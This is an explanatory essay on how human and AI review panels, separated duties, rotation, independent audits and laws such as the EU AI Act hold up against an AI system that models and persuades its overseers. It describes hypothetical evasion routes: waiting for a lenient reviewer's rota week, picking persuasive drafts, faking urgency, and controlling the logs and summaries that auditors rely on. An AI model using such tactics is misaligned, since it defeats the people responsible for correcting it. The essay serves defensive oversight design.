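An institution can also make its members' judgments more alike. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* recommends checklists for judging debates, partly because checklists have made courtroom decisions vary less from judge to judge. That is fairer to the people on trial, but if a company's reviewers all follow one checklist, they may all miss a flaw that isn't on it.

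### AI judges that make the same mistakes

A company might fill the extra seats with AI systems because human reviewers are expensive, but asking one model several times adds very little. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly the errors of repeated samples from one model were correlated, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

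Models from different developers are only somewhat better. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models on four tasks, including code review. For openly available models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. Their measure treats each verdict as a hidden score that falls above or below a cutoff, and under that model a majority vote among infinitely many judges is still wrong with probability

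Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is one judge's accuracy, ρ is the correlation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this comes to about 14%. However many such judges the company adds, it can reduce the error rate only from 20% to 14%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the problem as a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number is

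k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the errors of nine models from seven developers had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. In another test, *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best panel of three small models beat the best single one by 0.06 percentage points.

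Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many votes, between 4.0 and 5.8. The comparison favors people more than it appears to, because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. Any mistake that most of them made counted as the right answer, so the estimate can't detect the shared blind spots that matter most here.

Correlated errors also make unanimity hard to interpret. Suppose five reviewers each approve 80% of sound reports, independently of one another, but a bad report fools all five 25% of the time and otherwise fools none. All five will approve 33% of sound reports and 25% of bad ones, so unanimous approval is weak evidence that a report is sound. A four-to-one vote would prove that it is, because a bad report never splits the panel. The example is extreme, but Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a split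 vote whenever errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones.

A company can measure how much its reviewers' errors overlap by planting, for example, 200 flawed reports among their ordinary work. If two reviewers each miss 20 and their errors are independent, they should miss about 2 of the same reports. If they miss 15 of the same ones, the second signature adds little, and the company should look for a different sort of second reviewer. It should also set the number of votes needed for approval according to how serious each kind of mistake is. In Li and Hai's data, setting the threshold this way accounted for about four fifths of the improvement over simple majority voting, and allowing for correlated errors accounted for the rest.

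### Ways to divide a decision

Organisations can avoid relying on one person by separating duties, which means giving the steps of a task to different people or systems. The AI that writes the payment code, for example, can't also write its tests, approve them and put the code live. Someone who has been talked into a bad change then can't complete it alone. The protection disappears if the tester quietly asks the same AI to write the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on Claude's review of the company's misalignment risk assessment. Such a review may well find errors, but it can't replace an independent one because the assessment is about Claude models.

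A two-person rule requires two people to approve the same action, as when a bank vault needs two keys. It stops a system that has persuaded only one of them. It fails if each relies on the other to do the checking. An engineer who misses 1% of flaws when she works alone might miss 10% once she knows that somebody else will look. If a security reviewer also misses 10%, and their errors are independent, the pair will miss 1%, as many as she missed alone. They will miss more if they tend to overlook the same flaws. A company can reduce this problem by having each of them record a verdict before seeing the other's.

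Rotation moves reviewers between systems every few weeks, so the system's record of two hundred reviews by this engineer loses much of its value, as does any trust it has built with her. But the system can still use what it has learned about engineers in general, and her replacement will know less about the code. A predictable rota may even help the system. Suppose nine out of ten reviewers would reject a particular flawed draft and the tenth would approve it. A system that can wait for the tenth reviewer's week will get the draft approved every time, compared with one time in ten if software picks the reviewer at random after the draft is submitted.

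Outside auditors don't share a company's wish to launch an AI system, provided the company doesn't choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested the effect of auditor independence in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the firms that checked their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditors chosen and paid by an AI company have the same incentive to report favorable results, though AI systems are harder to audit than factory pollution.

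An appeal takes a decision to people who had no part in it. They can correct an error that the original reviewers would repeat, but only if somebody notices the error and the damage can still be undone. An appeal can also give an adversarial system another try. If the engineer passes 1% of flawed reports and an appeal board passes 1% of those she rejects, the system's chance of getting a flawed report through nearly doubles. Appeals against approvals therefore make the company safer. Allowing appeals against refusals makes it less safe, but without them, honest requests that were wrongly refused would stay refused.

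Like the engineer, the appeal board should look at the evidence before reading the system's reasons. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

### What happens in real organisations

No well-known experiment has tested these checks against an AI that models everyone in a company. Fraudulent emails are a partial comparison, because their senders also choose messages for their effect on employees.

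In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than others. Training shown immediately after a click reduced the later failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The message mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their email password, while 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy.

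A small improvement in each person does little to protect an organisation when an attacker needs only one mistake. If an attacker writes to 100 people, somebody will almost certainly click, whether each person's chance of clicking is 10% or 8.3%. Training the engineer and her colleagues to resist manipulation would have the same weakness if any one of them could release the payment change. Requiring several of them to agree would be more useful.

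Organisations do better when any one person can raise the alarm. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training after a failed test didn't help and may have made people more likely to fall for later phishing emails. But a button for reporting suspicious messages let the company detect new campaigns quickly, and employees kept using it. Although an attacker could get in by fooling one employee, a single suspicious recipient could expose the attack. For the same reason, the engineer's company should require several people to approve a dangerous change and allow any one of them to stop it.

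Professional reviewers may not stop it if an automated adviser tells them that everything is fine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong:

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
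| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time after bad advice.

Governments often rely on this kind of review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee automated decisions in areas such as criminal justice and welfare. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can make matters worse by making a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. The official who signs the decision may also take the blame for the agency's choice to use the algorithm.

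Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit that justification to public review. People would then make the main decision before the system has produced anything tailored to a particular reviewer, though they would still have to judge the evidence. The engineer's company could do something similar by not counting her signature as a safeguard until it has tested her with planted flaws and measured how many she catches.

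### European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border control.

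These duties don't apply yet. EU lawmakers have postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

An institution that uses a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, asks what would happen if courts assigned oversight to the same judges who use the system in their cases, and finds the task too big for them alone. A judge who sees one case at a time would struggle to notice that a tool is wrong about a whole category of cases, just as the engineer can't see from one report which of her weaknesses the system has learned.

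A separate ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A regulator would find it hard to prove a violation by a system that picked one of 300 drafts, particularly if every sentence in the chosen draft were true. The ban gives developers a reason to prevent manipulation but can't help the engineer recognise it.

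### An outside review of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026. Companies give METR access to models but don't pay it for its work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the company's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was correct would have missed both problems.

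The later dispute concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

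METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, and that the public report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

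The public could read METR's conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster, which may be true but also suits its own interests. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether they affected its findings, so readers at least knew where evidence was missing.

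Reviewers had different terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR received internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks, but it did not ask to try the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which would allow a check that doesn't depend on the company's permission.

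An auditor who works from records also depends on whoever keeps them. If an AI system writes the logs, summarises the experiments and drafts the answers to the auditor's questions, it can control what the auditor sees as easily as what the engineer sees. The auditor would need raw data from equipment the system can't alter, and ideally the chance to run some tests.

### Does the system have to win everywhere at once?

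The pessimist can reply that institutions consist of people, so a system that can predict each member can predict what they will decide together. In one respect, a group is easier to predict than a person. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 60% chance of approving a borderline report. The system can be only 60% sure that one reviewer will approve it, but 68% sure that a majority of five will and about 98% sure that a majority of 101 will. A large group averages out the random errors that make individuals hard to predict, but not the systematic ones.

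The defenders answer that prediction alone isn't enough when several people must all approve. In the earlier example, a system that picked its best draft got past the engineer 45% of the time. If three reviewers with unrelated weaknesses had to approve, even a draft with a 45% chance of getting past each of them would get past all three only 9% of the time. In the other 91% of cases, at least one reviewer would find a serious flaw and could warn the others. A perfect predictor could avoid those failures only by finding a draft that all three would approve, and there may not be one.

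The system may also have to act without seeing the deliberation. When it talks to the engineer, it can use each of her answers to correct its next prediction. If three reviewers meet in a closed room, it has to prepare everything in advance, and one of them may mention a customer's phone call that isn't in its data. But it only needs to predict the verdict, not every remark, and it can learn from past verdicts. The company would lose the benefit of the closed room if an AI assistant took the minutes and stored them where the system could read them.

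This answer assumes that the reviewers really are separate, and a company can end that separation without changing any rules. The easiest way is to give them all the same AI adviser. Suppose five inexperienced radiologists each read a scan with help from the same software and then vote. If their errors were otherwise independent, the rates in the mammography study imply that the majority would be right 94% of the time when the software was right and 6% of the time when it was wrong. An adversary would only have to mislead the software. Advisers from different developers might help a little, but the correlations among AI judges suggest that they would often be wrong together.

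Reviewers who think independently can still fail if they all rely on the same information. If an engineer, a security reviewer and a finance manager all read the AI system's summary of the tests, one omission can mislead all three. At least one of them should work from the code and the raw test results without reading the summary.

Haste has a similar effect because fewer people have to approve a change. Most organisations let one senior person approve an urgent repair at night, so a system that can make a change look urgent has to persuade one person instead of three.

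Institutional checks are hardest to make work when the reviewers all want to be convinced. Three reviewers may have different jobs and separate evidence, but if they all lose their bonuses when the launch is delayed, they have the same reason to accept a reassuring report. The system can then persuade all three without a detailed model of any of them, by giving them the conclusion they hope for. The Gujarat auditors could already measure the pollution, but they began reporting it accurately once the factories no longer chose and paid them. The engineer's company could likewise give the power to stop a launch to someone who loses nothing by using it and can't be replaced by the people waiting for the launch.
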